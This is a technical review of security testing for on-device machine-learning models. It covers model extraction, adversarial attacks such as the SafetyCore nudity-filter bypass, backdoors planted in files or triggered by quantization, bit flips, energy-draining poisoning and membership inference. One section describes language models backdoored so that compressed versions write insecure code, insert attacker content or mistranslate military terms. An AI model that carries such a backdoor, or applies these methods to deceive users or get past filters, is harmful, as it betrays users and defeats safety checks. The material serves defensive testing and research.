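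Li and colleagues got these results on image models they compiled themselves with two standard compilers, so the results don't show how often the method would work on commercial apps. They acknowledge that obscuring the machine code could defeat the method, and they haven't adapted it to language models. Language models usually keep their weights in separate files, though, where a tester can look for them directly.

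### Inferring the structure from power or cache measurements

If the model runs inside a trusted execution environment, the tester may be unable to read its file or memory. The tester can still learn something about the computation through side channels, such as its power use and its effects on hardware shared with other programs.

A phone's power use changes as the model works through its layers. Huang and colleagues describe an attack by Liu and Wang, who recorded the power use of open-source models whose architectures they knew. They trained a model to predict the architecture from these recordings, then applied it to recordings of a target model. The attack requires a power monitor but no code inside the target app.

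Cache attacks exploit the cache, the small, fast memory where a processor keeps recently used data. The attacker's program fills part of the cache with its own data, waits while the target model runs, and then times how long reading the data back takes. A slow read means something, probably the model, has pushed the attacker's data out. Huang and colleagues cite DeepCache, which uses the pattern of slow reads to identify the operations in a compiled model and their settings.

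An architecture without weights cannot make useful predictions, but an attacker who knows it can tell what kind of surrogate to train. Some researchers report recovering weights as well. Nayan and colleagues list 14 attacks based on side channels and other hardware traffic. Eight of them target the weights or the whole model, and none of those eight had public code. The team reproduced only two of the 14, one that recovers the architecture and another that imitates the model's behaviour. For most testers, side channels are therefore worth trying only after the other routes have failed, and only if the model is valuable enough to justify the equipment and time.

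### Failed attempts and tolerated copies

The failed attempts to copy models in the app studies give some support to Huang and colleagues' point that custom encryption and unusual frameworks can hinder theft. But Sun and colleagues limited themselves to simple tools and two hours per app. A competitor who wants a particular model can spend weeks on it, so a tester who fails to copy a model should report the methods, skill and time involved instead of declaring it safe.

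A model that appears in several apps also needs testing in all of them, because an attacker can extract it from whichever app protects it least. Sun and colleagues found the same encrypted model in 81 apps. It performs liveness detection, which checks that the camera is pointed at a real person and not a photograph. Other apps also used the models they extracted from 18 apps, bringing the number of affected apps to 347.

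Some developers don't regard a readable model as a flaw. Sun and colleagues contacted 12 companies whose models they had obtained, and five replied. Two had no practical way to protect their models, and one of these assumed that malicious users might eventually get some model data but couldn't make practical use of it. That assumption looks optimistic, because more than 81% of the apps in the study contained models that an attacker could use directly. Agyemang and colleagues sent Apple three reports, all of which it declined, but none covered readable weights, so their study doesn't establish Apple's view on the issue.

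Whether copying does harm in itself depends on the model. Face++, a Chinese supplier of face-recognition software, charged between $50,000 and $200,000 a year for a licence to use its models offline, so a stolen copy could lose it a sale. Apple doesn't sell its message filter separately, so a copy matters mainly because it helps an attacker find messages that fool the filter. A developer can reasonably accept that risk and leave the weights readable, but should then test the filter against attackers who have the weights.

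## Testing with inputs crafted to cause errors

An attacker who has a model's weights can calculate an adversarial example instead of finding one by guesswork. For a model f with loss L, and an input x whose right answer is y, the attacker looks for the change δ that will

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

The condition is the perturbation budget. This form of the attack is untargeted, meaning it succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong answer in advance and looks for the δ that minimises the loss for that answer.

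### How small changes add up

The simplest image model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Changing value i by δᵢ changes the score by wᵢδᵢ. To raise the score as far as the budget allows, the attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative, so that every change pushes the same way. The total shift is

ε × Σ|wᵢ|

A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the weights average 0.001 in absolute value, their absolute values sum to about 150.5, and an ε of 0.01 shifts the score by about 1.5. On a scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.01 is between two and three of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, which most people wouldn't notice. But if the model uses a sigmoid function to turn its score into a probability, a shift from −0.75 to 0.75 raises that probability from 32% to 68%.

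Random noise of the same size changes the score far less, because its effects mostly cancel out. If every weight is 0.001 in size and each value goes up or down by 0.01 at random, the score typically moves by about 0.004. Testing a model with random noise is therefore a poor way to predict how well it will withstand an attack.

Neural networks aren't linear, but over a small enough change most of them behave roughly as if they were, with the gradient in place of the weights. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) relies on this. It calculates the gradient once and moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

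x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and "sign" keeps only whether each of the gradient's components is positive or negative.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one, because the best direction changes as the picture changes:

xₜ₊₁ = Proj(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL))

The step size is α, and "Proj" pulls back any value that has moved more than ε from the original. With ε = 8 and α = 2 on a scale from 0 to 255, a value that starts at 100 and is pushed up at every step goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108, then stays there. PGD takes longer than FGSM but usually finds more damaging changes within the same limit ε.

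### Rebuilding a model to get its gradients

Both methods need gradients, and a phone runtime such as LiteRT has no function for calculating them. Quantization adds a second obstacle when the model also rounds the numbers that pass between its layers. A tiny change to the input then often has no effect, while a slightly larger one makes the output jump, so a graph of the output looks like a staircase. Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues explain in *Breaking TinyML* (2026) that the gradient is zero on each step and undefined at each jump. It therefore doesn't show the attacker which way to change the input.

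Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, dealt with both obstacles by rebuilding the model. Their tool, REOM, converts a .tflite file to ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks, and from there to PyTorch, which can calculate gradients. Existing converters managed this for only 16 of the 244 models the team had taken from Android apps. REOM makes three kinds of repair between the two conversions:

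- It turns the stored integers back into decimals, using the scale and zero point in the file.
- It replaces operations that PyTorch can't handle with simple arithmetic. Quantizing a number, for example, becomes a division, an addition and a clip, with no rounding.
- When it meets an unknown operation, it looks for a supported one with a similar name, runs both on 100 random inputs and accepts the substitute if the outputs nearly match.

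With these repairs REOM converted 226 of the 244 models (93%). All 18 failures involved custom or outdated operations.

A rebuilt copy differs slightly from the original, partly because it skips some of the rounding. For each of nine image classifiers, the copy's accuracy was within 1.4 percentage points of the original's. The team used the copies to prepare attacks, then tried those attacks on the original phone models, which is the right test because users run the originals.

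For comparison, they also prepared attacks on surrogates, which were similar public models fine-tuned on suitable pictures. They measured the size of each change by its ℓ2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. They counted only pictures the phone model had classified correctly before the change. The table gives the lowest and highest untargeted success rates among the nine models.

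| ℓ2 distance | Attack prepared on the rebuilt copy | Attack prepared on a surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.6% to 90% | 0% to 5% |
| 0.1 | 15% to 96% | 0.2% to 20% |
| 1.0 | 96% to 100% | 2% to 41% |

The paper's main result is that attack success rose from 10.23% to 89.03% with changes a hundred times smaller. Both figures come from one model, which recognises everyday objects and was the most fragile of the nine at the smallest distance. Changes of that size fooled the sign-language model on only 0.6% of pictures. Comparing the two methods at the same distance is fairer, and the rebuilt copy still works much better. At a distance of 1.0, even targeted attacks succeeded on at least 72% of pictures with the copy, compared with at most 11% with a surrogate.

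### Attacking through a surrogate

Testers still need surrogates when they can't extract the model or can't rebuild it. An attack can transfer from one model to another because models trained for the same task tend to have similar boundaries between classes. A change that pushes a picture across a boundary in the surrogate will often push it across a similar one in the target.

This works better when the surrogate is closer to the target model, and many app developers make a close surrogate easy to find by fine-tuning a public model for their own task. Smart App Attack identifies the public parent and builds the surrogate from it. Huang and colleagues report that it succeeded against 38 of 53 Android apps with models fine-tuned this way. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe another study that matched the models in ten apps to public ones and got more than three times the success rate of blind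 attacks in every app. *A First Look at On-Device Models in iOS Apps* extends the idea to real iOS apps. According to Huang and colleagues, the researchers used the apps' Android versions as surrogates.

If the target wasn't built from a public model, the attacker can train a surrogate on the target's own outputs. Huckelberry and colleagues did this with models for microcontrollers, the very small processors in products such as doorbells and parking sensors. Their simulated attacker saw only the predicted label and knew nothing about the model's structure. They ran 50,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny images in ten classes, through the target and trained a much larger network on the resulting labels. The surrogates gave the same label as their targets on 82% to 84% of inputs.

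The surrogate was close enough to the target for attacks to transfer. With ε = 8/255, attacks prepared on the surrogate cut the target's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 47.3 percentage points, from 85.3% to 38.0%. The best rival attack that could also see the model's confidence scores cut accuracy by only 19.7 points. Rivals that see only labels often succeed, but they need thousands of queries for every picture they alter. The surrogate's 50,000 queries are needed only once, and would take at least 28 minutes at the test camera's top speed of 30 frames a second. The test made the attack easier in one respect, because the queries came from the target's training data. Someone attacking a commercial doorbell would have to find similar pictures elsewhere.

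### How many real models fail

For *Understanding Real-world Threats to Deep Learning Models in Android Apps*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2022) collected 245 different models from 62,583 apps and tried nine attacks with ε = 16/255. They counted a model as defeated if any one attack worked on at least 80% of the test samples. Standard attacks defeated 16 models (6.53%). After the team adapted its tests to the apps, the total rose to 116 (47.35%).

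Without adaptation, the attack software could handle only 21 of the 245 models, and it succeeded against 16 of them. The low success rate across all 245 is therefore not evidence that real models resist attack. For another 156 models, the team first had to work out how the app prepared its images and what each output meant, and attacks then succeeded against 80. Attacks also succeeded against 7 of the 27 models that the team had to copy from the device's memory and 13 of the 41 that it could query only through the app.

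The second figure is probably too low. The team writes that it attacked only image models, but its total of 245 seems to include audio and text models as well. It also considered it impossible to turn a .tflite model back into its original form, and used weaker attacks where it had no gradients. More than half of the 245 models were .tflite files, the kind that REOM later rebuilt. The gradients or settings may also have been poor, since FGSM defeated 80 models and PGD only 74. With reliable gradients, PGD's many small steps should do at least as well as FGSM's single large one.

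At about the same time, *Automation Slicing and Testing for in-App Deep Learning Models* (Wu, Liang and colleagues, 2022) described a tool that rebuilds an app's model in a form that supports gradients. The tool also recovers the app's own code for preparing inputs and interpreting outputs. Testers need this code because a mistake in preparing inputs can look like a weakness in the model. One object detector gave wrong results on a picture with no adversarial changes when the team resized it to 256 × 256 pixels instead of 300 × 300.

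Of the 100 models tested, 56 failed under ten steps of PGD with ε = 8, and 78 failed with ε = 16. A classifier failed if its label changed on more than 60% of inputs, a lower threshold than Deng and colleagues used, and the test used only 20 pictures per model. More than half of the models were style-transfer models, which can, for example, make a photo look like a painting. These failed if the altered input made the output picture look different enough. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report potential weaknesses in 47% of the commercial apps tested with TIM, apparently a later version of the tool.

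Developers can't use the percentages to predict how their own model will do, because the percentages depend too much on the budget, the threshold and the mix of models. REOM's results aren't enough for that prediction either, since Zhou and colleagues attacked only nine models, which they chose because large public sets of test pictures existed for them.

Results from these studies also conflict on whether quantization protects a model. Deng and colleagues quantized 20 models from real apps and attacked both versions of each. At a budget of 0.02, success rates on the quantized versions were as much as 5 to 10 percentage points lower, and they concluded that quantization makes models somewhat more robust. But they traced the effect to gradient masking, in which the model's gradients become less useful to the attacker while its weaknesses remain. The success rate of one attack that depends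 less on gradients fell by only 1 to 2 points.

On quantized models, Huckelberry and colleagues' surrogate attack beat rival attacks that used confidence scores, but on full-precision models it did worse than existing attacks. This suggests that the rivals struggled on quantized models because of the rounding, not because those models were more robust. A low success rate from direct attacks on a quantized model is therefore weak evidence that it is safe. Testers should prepare the attack on a copy with smooth gradients and then check that it works on the release build.

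### A nudity filter on Android phones

In November 2024 Google introduced SafetyCore, an Android service that checks pictures on the phone for nudity and other sensitive content. Google Messages uses it to blur such pictures and show a warning. In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) attacked the service on a Pixel 6 running Android 15.

The team found the model as an ordinary .tflite file. It takes a 224 × 224 colour picture and outputs four numbers. An attacker also needs a loss to maximise, and the file didn't include the one Google had used in training, so the team inferred it by running pictures through the model. Some outputs rose above 0.5 for explicit pictures, while all stayed below 0.5 for harmless ones. Together with the sigmoid function at the end of the network, this suggested separate yes-or-no labels, for which developers normally use a standard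 loss. The team then used REOM to build a copy with gradients, found no significant difference between the copy and the quantized original, and ran PGD.

Researchers altered three harmless pictures until the extracted model classified them as explicit, then sent them to an Android phone. Google Messages blurred all three and displayed its warning. This is better evidence than a test on the model alone, because it shows that the alterations still worked after the app had processed the pictures.

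The test is also very small, and the team gives no success rate over a large sample. Even if the three pictures had been chosen at random, an attack that works only 37% of the time would succeed on all three in about one of every 20 such tests.

An attacker would more likely want the opposite result, an explicit picture that the filter lets through. The team didn't illustrate that case for ethical reasons, but says the method is the same. It concludes that attackers can fully bypass the filter with any picture, since all Android devices share the model. Three pictures are too few to support that claim. A picture that works on one phone should work on others with the same version of the model, but disguising an explicit picture may be harder than getting a harmless one blocked. The team also acknowledges that adversarial examples may stop working when Google changes the model.

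### Text messages and tables of numbers

Gradients are harder to use on text, because an attacker can't change a letter by 0.01. Attackers can instead alter the embedding, the list of numbers that represents the text, and then look for real characters that produce something similar. Agyemang and colleagues fooled the Indian-English message filter without this method. Adding zero-width spaces changed 13 of its 20 labels, which cut its accuracy from 100% to 35%. The team didn't establish why the attack works, but the invisible characters probably break familiar words into pieces that weren't in the model's training data.

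Apple's second model, which sorts the transactional messages, offers little extra protection. It receives the same text, and the same attack changed its label on 10 of the 20 messages. Only five of those were among the 13 that the first model had mislabeled under attack, so just two messages kept both original labels.

Phishers may not need to disguise their messages, since the filters labelled eight or nine of the ten undisguised phishing messages as transactional. Agyemang and colleagues conclude that the filter works against promotional spam but not against phishing. However, they recorded only the labels and didn't check where the Messages app would have put the messages.

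Other Apple models take tables of numbers, such as battery readings. Many of these models are tree ensembles, which combine the results of many decision trees. A tree's output changes only when an input value crosses a threshold, so there is no useful gradient to follow. Testers therefore alter the values directly. When the team deleted half of the input values, a model that sorts people by income changed its output in 67% of tests, and one that predicts iPhone charging changed its output in 61%.

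For models that output a quantity instead of a label, the team compared the shift in output with the normal spread of the model's predictions. Dividing every input value by ten moved one scheduling model's output by 13.1 on average, about five times the standard deviation of its ordinary predictions.

These results are better evidence of how the models handle missing or faulty data than of a risk from attackers. A stranger can't delete half of a phone's battery readings. An app on the same phone might be able to pass bad values to some system models, but the team tested the models directly and didn't try this route.

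### Getting the input to the model

An altered picture may lose its effect before it reaches the model. Apps often compress and resize images, and JPEG compression discards fine detail, including part of what the attacker added. Guyomard and colleagues avoided both problems by saving their pictures at the size the model expects, as PNG files, which keep every pixel. Their test therefore doesn't show how well the attack would work on an ordinary photo that the app has to shrink. Deng and colleagues tested 20 models from real apps and found that JPEG compression and a similar technique reduced attack success by an average of 17%. This is a modest obstacle, and an attacker who expects compression can account for it when altering the picture.

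Even saving a picture can undo a very small change, because ordinary image files round colour values to whole numbers. If values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 distance of 0.1 spread evenly over a 224 × 224 picture changes each value by about a fifteenth of one colour step, which rounding would erase. Some of the smallest changes that Zhou and colleagues tested might not survive this. Testers should save and reload the altered picture before measuring the success rate.

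Delivering an attack through a camera is harder still, because distance, angle and lighting vary. Attackers can allow for some of this variation by searching for a pattern that works across many views. Wu and colleagues attacked an app that recognises hot dogs by placing 50 images of a knife, at different sizes and angles, on a grid background. They adjusted the grid until the model mistook the knife for a hot dog. With the pattern as a tablecloth, the model's confidence that the knife was a hot dog rose from 0.01 to 0.97. In a navigation app, strips of paper tape on a road made the model miss lanes or misidentify them. A specially printed background cut a receipt scanner's confidence from 0.99 to 0.10.

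People can see all of these changes, so a cap on each pixel value is much less relevant than whether anyone would find a patterned tablecloth or a piece of tape suspicious. Wu and colleagues show a handful of scenes but give no success rates for different distances or weather, which a developer of a driving app would need.

Other physical scenarios are hypothetical. Deng and colleagues trained a surrogate for a dash-cam app's traffic-light model, and eight of ten adversarial pictures fooled the original. They suggest that an attacker could put a fake red light on the car ahead, but don't report trying it. Huckelberry and colleagues mention stickers that hide a car from a parking sensor, but in their experiments they sent images straight into the hardware in place of the camera's signal.

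The doubts that Huang and colleagues raise about delivering crafted inputs apply no more to SafetyCore than to the message filter, because the sender of a picture controls what SafetyCore receives. The phone's owner may also be the attacker. Deng and colleagues point out that users could disguise explicit pictures to get them past an app's filter, and a fraudster facing a bank's face check controls everything in front of the camera. Developers of such apps should test as if the attacker can choose any input. An app that identifies plants from its users' own photos needs less of this testing, since few people would gain from fooling it.

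## Testing tampering with weights, hidden triggers and energy use

An attacker who can't control the inputs to a model on a victim's phone may try to change the model instead. The attacker can edit the model file after release, plant hidden behaviour before the developer ships the model, or cause hardware faults that change stored bits. These attacks require very different access, so testers should report them separately.

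| Type of corruption | Access the attacker needs | How a tester reproduces it safely |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a deployed file | Permission to write to the file, or a way to distribute an altered copy of the app | Edit the file on a real or virtual phone the tester owns, then restore it and compare hashes |
| Planting a backdoor before delivery | Influence over the training, or over a public model that the developer downloads | Train a small model with a harmless trigger and put it through the real conversion process |
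| Flipping bits through hardware faults | A program running on the same device, or physical access to the chip | Flip bits in a software copy of the weights; attempt real faults only on spare hardware |

A developer could accidentally release a model that contains a test backdoor, so testers should keep the altered model out of shared folders and public repositories and delete it after testing.

### An extra branch in the model

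Attackers usually plant a backdoor during training, by adding examples that pair the trigger with a wrong label. They can't do this directly to a finished phone model, which normally supports only inference. *DeepPayload* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2021) instead leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a second, much smaller network to the file. This is the Android attack in the ATLAS case study.

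Both networks receive the same picture. The small one, with about 30,000 weights, estimates the probability that the trigger is present. Neural networks have no "if" statement, so the team built one out of arithmetic:

output = m × (attacker's answer) + (1 − m) × (model's own answer)

Here m is 1 if the estimated probability is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a pet classifier gives a photo of a cat a 10% chance of being a dog, and the attacker wants 99%. The altered model outputs 10% for the ordinary photo and 99% if the trigger is also in view.

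The attacker needs no access to the app's training data. The team started with five photos of each trigger and used software to paste them into thousands of public pictures at different sizes and angles. They then tested the detector on photos taken by 30 people. The 93.5% success rate given in the paper is the detector's overall accuracy, which includes pictures without the trigger. The trigger set off the backdoor in 89% of photos with an alert icon on a phone screen, 73% of those with a face mask and 58% of those with a handwritten letter T.

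Adding the branch to five standard networks slowed each by less than 2 milliseconds and cut accuracy by 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points. A developer could easily mistake a drop this small for an effect of quantization.

The attack worked on 54 of 116 Android apps, meaning that the app still ran normally with the altered model. Of the 62 failures, 34 were apps that resisted repackaging, for example by checking the developer's signature. The other 28 were due to limits of the tool, such as file formats it couldn't read. A more complete tool might have succeeded on as many as 82 apps (71%).

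A tester who has the original model can find an added branch by comparing the structures of the original and the suspect model. Later attacks are harder to spot this way. Huang and colleagues describe MalModel, which hides its payload among the model's parameters, and BARWM, which leaves the structure unchanged and gives each picture its own barely visible trigger.

### Rewriting a few weights

An attacker can also change a model's behaviour by rewriting its weights directly. TYPHON, a 2026 attack summarised in a survey by Huang and colleagues, rebuilds a deployed model in a writable form, calculates new values for selected weights without training, and writes them in. The altered model can perform worse in general, or contain a backdoor while still handling ordinary inputs well. Huang and colleagues call TYPHON the first practical attack of its kind on phone models, but the same researcher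 led both the survey and the TYPHON work.

An attacker may not need to know a model's weights to tamper with them. *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* presents a method that replaces part of a network and requires knowing only its architecture. Keeping the weights secret is therefore not enough to prevent tampering if the architecture has leaked and the attacker can write to the model file.

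Agyemang and colleagues ran a much simpler test on two Apple models. One chooses between grouping a user's events and showing the most recent. When the team replaced four of its weights (16 bytes) with extreme values, its output switched from grouping to most recent on seven of eight test inputs, each with a probability of 1.0, and became an even split on the eighth. The other model predicts whether a user will engage with a widget. Reversing the signs of 64 bytes of weights in its final layer switched its prediction from "Not Engaged" to "Engaged" on every test input.

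The sixteen bytes the team changed in the first model make up about 8% of its weight file, which is only 208 bytes. A developer who ran a few ordinary inputs through either altered model would notice that something was wrong. The phone loaded and ran the altered weights, and the team found no check that would have stopped it, but the results don't show that an attacker could change a large model this easily without spoiling its normal behaviour.

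The test conditions also limit what the results mean for users. The edits required a jailbroken phone with its seal suspended. The team loaded the altered files and read their predictions through Core ML's programming interface, but never observed an iPhone service acting on those predictions. They only inferred from the lack of file checks that an attacker who controls how the phone starts up could make the changes last.

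They also corrupted some files that are stored beside the weights and describe how the models can be retrained on the phone. The predictions didn't change. Testers should include a control like this because it confirms which files the phone uses for inference.

### Flipping bits in memory

An attacker who can't write to the file may still be able to change the weights once the phone has loaded them into memory. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program accesses some rows of a memory chip so rapidly that bits in neighbouring rows flip.

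The damage depends heavily on which bit flips. The 8-bit integer 19 is 00010011 in binary. Flipping the last bit gives 18, so with a scale of 0.02 the weight changes from 0.38 to 0.36. Flipping the first bit gives 10010011, which the processor reads as −109, and the weight becomes −2.18. In a 32-bit floating-point weight, a single flip can turn 0.371 into about 10³⁸. Quantization therefore limits the damage from one flip, unless the flip hits a scale factor, which is usually stored at higher precision.

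Testers can simulate these faults by flipping bits one at a time in a copy of the model and measuring the loss of accuracy. This shows which bits matter, but not whether an attacker could flip them on a real phone. That depends partly on the memory chip and where the phone puts the model. Models compiled into programs need testing too, since Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *NDSS 2025*, report pervasive vulnerabilities to bit-flip attacks in such programs.

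None of the phone attacks in Huang and colleagues' taxonomy relies on bit flips, so most app developers can reasonably leave hardware tests until last. Makers of doorbells and sensors have more reason to run them, because strangers can often handle these devices. Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite a survey that lists deliberate hardware faults among the known attacks on microcontrollers.

### A backdoor that appears after quantization

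A developer can also introduce a backdoor unknowingly by converting a model that looked clean. Suppose two full-precision models are identical except for one weight, which is 0.3699 in one and 0.3701 in the other. Dividing these weights by a scale of 0.02 gives 18.495, which rounds to 18, and 18.505, which rounds to 19. The phone reads them back as 0.36 and 0.38, so rounding has made the difference between them a hundred times larger.

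Rounding can also hide a difference. Every weight between 0.37 and 0.39 becomes 19, so an attacker can move a weight anywhere in that range without changing the release build at all. Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks*, built an attack on this:

1. They trained a full-precision model with an ordinary backdoor and noted the integer to which each weight rounded.
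2. They retrained the model to give correct answers even when the trigger was present. Whenever a weight moved out of the range for its integer, they pulled it back.

The retrained model no longer responds to the trigger, but its weights still round to those of the version with the backdoor. Although rounding changes each weight by at most half a step, these changes add up across millions of weights, much as small changes to pixels do in an adversarial image.

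The team tried this on three standard networks and three sets of pictures, with a small white square as the trigger. The nine full-precision models gave the attacker's answer on at most 1.04% of pictures with the square. After conversion to 8 bits with TensorFlow Lite, they gave it on 98.8% to 100% of those pictures. Accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed within a quarter of a percentage point of a clean quantized model's, so an accuracy test would have missed the attack both before and after conversion. Google's TensorFlow Lite team confirmed that it couldn't fix the problem by changing its software, since the problem comes from how quantization after training works in general.

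Testers therefore need to check the release build for backdoors as well as the original model. In 2021, Ma and colleagues thought most users wouldn't check the release build, partly because standard detectors need gradients, which no available tool could recover from a .tflite file. Conversion tools such as REOM have since removed much of that obstacle.

The detectors are still unreliable. Neural Cleanse looks for a class that a suspiciously small change can make the model choose for any picture. It flagged only four of Ma and colleagues' nine quantized models. *Quantization Blindspots* (Pandey and Ye, 2025) tested five detectors on models with an ordinary backdoor, which was active at every precision. The detection rate was only 20% even at full precision, and it fell to zero on the 8-bit models, where the backdoor still worked more than 99% of the time.

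A clean result from a detector is therefore weak evidence at any precision. Testers can also run the original and the release build on the same inputs, some with added shapes and patterns, and investigate any large disagreement. This may still miss a trigger nobody thought to try, so the original model's source matters.

### Language models that change when compressed

With language models, quantization alone can be the trigger, and the compressed model then misbehaves even on ordinary requests.

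Early attacks of this kind worked only on simple rounding methods, for which an attacker can calculate each weight's range exactly. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) extended them to a popular family of rounding methods for GGUF, a file format for running language models on personal computers. These methods choose the scale for a whole block of weights together, so changing one weight can affect how others round. The extended attack therefore uses approximate ranges, which let most weights move only between their original and rounded values.

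Tests covered three language models and nine levels of GGUF compression, and one altered model could target all nine levels at once. The main reported gaps between the compressed and full-precision versions were 88.7 percentage points for writing insecure code, 85.0 for inserting content the attacker had chosen, and 30.1 for refusing harmless requests.

*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione et al., 2026) describes an attack on models that translate English into Ukrainian. The quantized models swapped "enemy" and "ally" in military messages. The team's measure of these swaps rose from zero in the 16-bit version to as much as 85.02% after quantization. The team used only synthetic messages and acknowledges that their regular wording may have made the swaps easier to learn. The result therefore shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it would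 succeed on real messages.

They also found that an attack designed for one quantization method may or may not survive another, and that the number of bits doesn't determine whether it does. An insider who knows which method the developer uses therefore has an advantage over an outsider who has to guess. A developer who ships 8-bit and 4-bit versions should test both, and repeat the tests after changing the conversion software.

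### Draining the battery

An attacker may want a model to use more power while still giving the right answers. Many networks replace negative intermediate values with zero, and some chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, showed that an attacker who controls part of the training can make those zeros scarce. For the examples under the attacker's control, training minimises

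loss − λE, where E = Σ a² ÷ (a² + σ)

Here a is an intermediate value, λ sets the strength of the attack and σ is a very small number. If σ is 0.000001, a value of zero adds nothing to E, while a value of 0.01 adds 0.99. E therefore roughly counts the nonzero values, and the attack increases it. The team reports that the attack can almost completely cancel the benefit of chips that skip zeros.

In *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested the attack on real phones by running a small image classifier continuously. On a phone with a Snapdragon 8 Gen 1 chip, the clean model used 16% of the battery and the most strongly poisoned one used 21%. On a phone with an older Snapdragon 845, consumption rose from 16% to 18% or 19%, but it did not increase steadily as the attack grew stronger, and the team drew no firm conclusion.

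Even the result on the newer chip is unclear. The battery reading rose from 16% to 21%, an increase of nearly a third, but multiplying the recorded current by the running time suggests that the poisoned model drew only about 4% more charge. It also finished sooner than the clean model, so this test doesn't show that the attack slows a phone down. With a second network, the battery reading rose from 16% to 20%, while current and running time barely changed.

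Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between the phones to the newer chip's more advanced accelerator. That fits the theory, since a chip that never skips zeros uses no extra energy when there are fewer of them. But the chips differ in many other ways, and the test didn't isolate the accelerator's effect. Testers should measure each kind of chip they support with an external power meter, and alternate clean and altered models so that heat affects both equally. Counting zeros among the intermediate values is a cheaper first check and doesn't need a phone.

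Inputs can also slow a model down. On Agyemang and colleagues' virtual iPhone, adding zero-width spaces to one phishing message raised the filter's processing time from 31 to 52 milliseconds. Nobody would notice that delay in a single message, and the team didn't test the effect of a large number of messages.

### If the attacker already has root

A common objection to this testing is that an attacker with root access already controls the phone. Someone who can rewrite system files can probably also read the owner's messages and replace apps, so editing a model gains them little. The objection is persuasive for the Core ML edits, which Agyemang and colleagues didn't report to Apple because exploiting them requires root.

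An attacker who corrupts a model before it reaches the phone never needs access to the phone, but does need someone to choose the model. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) assumes an attacker who uploads a model to a public site and has no control over what happens next. The people who download the model compress it themselves, which triggers the hidden behaviour. Volunteers often compress GGUF models and share the results, so an honest volunteer can spread a malicious model.

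Repackaged apps don't require root on the victim's phone either, because the attacker alters the app on their own computer. The attacker then only has to get people to install it.

Some apps download their models separately or keep them in storage that other apps can reach. Li and colleagues point out that an attacker could replace a model in transit or use a malicious app to overwrite it, but they didn't test either route at scale. Agyemang and colleagues left such tampering out of their threat model, but they found that 53 of the 102 Apple TV model artifacts they examined are identical to files on Apple's other platforms, so successfully tampering with one file could affect several kinds of device. Signed downloads should prevent substitution unless the attacker can sign files or bypass the signature check.

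The objection also holds only if the phone's owner is the victim. A fraudster trying to pass a bank's face check can jailbreak their own phone and edit the model as well as choose its input. The 54 apps that Li and colleagues found vulnerable included some that use face authentication. Developers of such apps should test edited model files, even though the attack may require root.

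## Testing what the model reveals about its training data

A model's weights depend on its training records, so someone with a copy of the model can try to infer those records from the weights. This puts the people described in the records at risk, even if they never owned a phone that runs the model. For instance, if a developer trained a model on records of patients with a particular disease, proving that someone's record was in the training set reveals their diagnosis.

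In membership inference, testers try to tell whether a given record was in the training data. In model inversion, they try to construct an input that resembles the training data for one class, such as one person's face. In extraction, they try to recover training text word for word from a language model.

### Comparing models with and without a record

Training lowers a model's loss on its training records, so the simplest membership test treats a low loss as a sign that a record was in the training data. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) showed in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that this test is unreliable. On one image model it was right about 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of pictures with the lowest losses, where it should have been most reliable. Some pictures are so easy that their loss is low whether or not the model trained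 on them.

Their likelihood ratio attack, LiRA, allows for the difficulty of each record:

1. Train many comparison models on random samples of similar data, half of them with the record in question and half without it.
2. Run each model on the record, note the probability p that it gives the right answer, and convert p to ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). The converted values roughly follow a bell curve.
3. Fit one curve to the models that trained on the record and another to those that didn't.
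4. Run the target model on the record, and divide the height of the first curve at the target's value by the height of the second.

Suppose the converted values average 4 for models trained with the record and 1 for models trained without it, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The target gives the right answer a probability of 97%, which converts to about 3.5. That value is about 20 times as likely under the first curve as under the second, which is strong evidence that the target was trained on the record. For an easy picture, the two curves would nearly coincide, and the ratio would stay close to 1 no matter how low the loss was.

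The team used 256 comparison models for most of its tests. Each takes six minutes to train, so training them one after another would take about 26 hours, but the same models can then be used to test every record. A version that needs less computation trains only models without the record being tested, and its detection rate was at most 20% lower.

### Why average accuracy misleads

Testers score a membership inference attack by its true-positive rate (TPR), the share of members it identifies, at a fixed false-positive rate (FPR), the share of non-members it wrongly labels as members. In Carlini and colleagues' main comparison, LiRA's average accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 63.8%, not far above the simple loss test's 59.4%. But at an FPR of 0.1%, LiRA identified 8.4% of members, while the loss test identified almost none.

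An attack's average accuracy can hide serious harm to a few people. An attack that identifies one user in a thousand with certainty and guesses for everyone else has an average accuracy of 50.05%. An attack that does barely better than a coin toss on every user can have the same average but expose nobody.

False accusations also outnumber correct ones when members are rare. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 candidates are members. At LiRA's rates, an attacker would name 84 members and 99 non-members. At an FPR of 10%, the attacker would name 9,900 non-members and at most 1,000 members.

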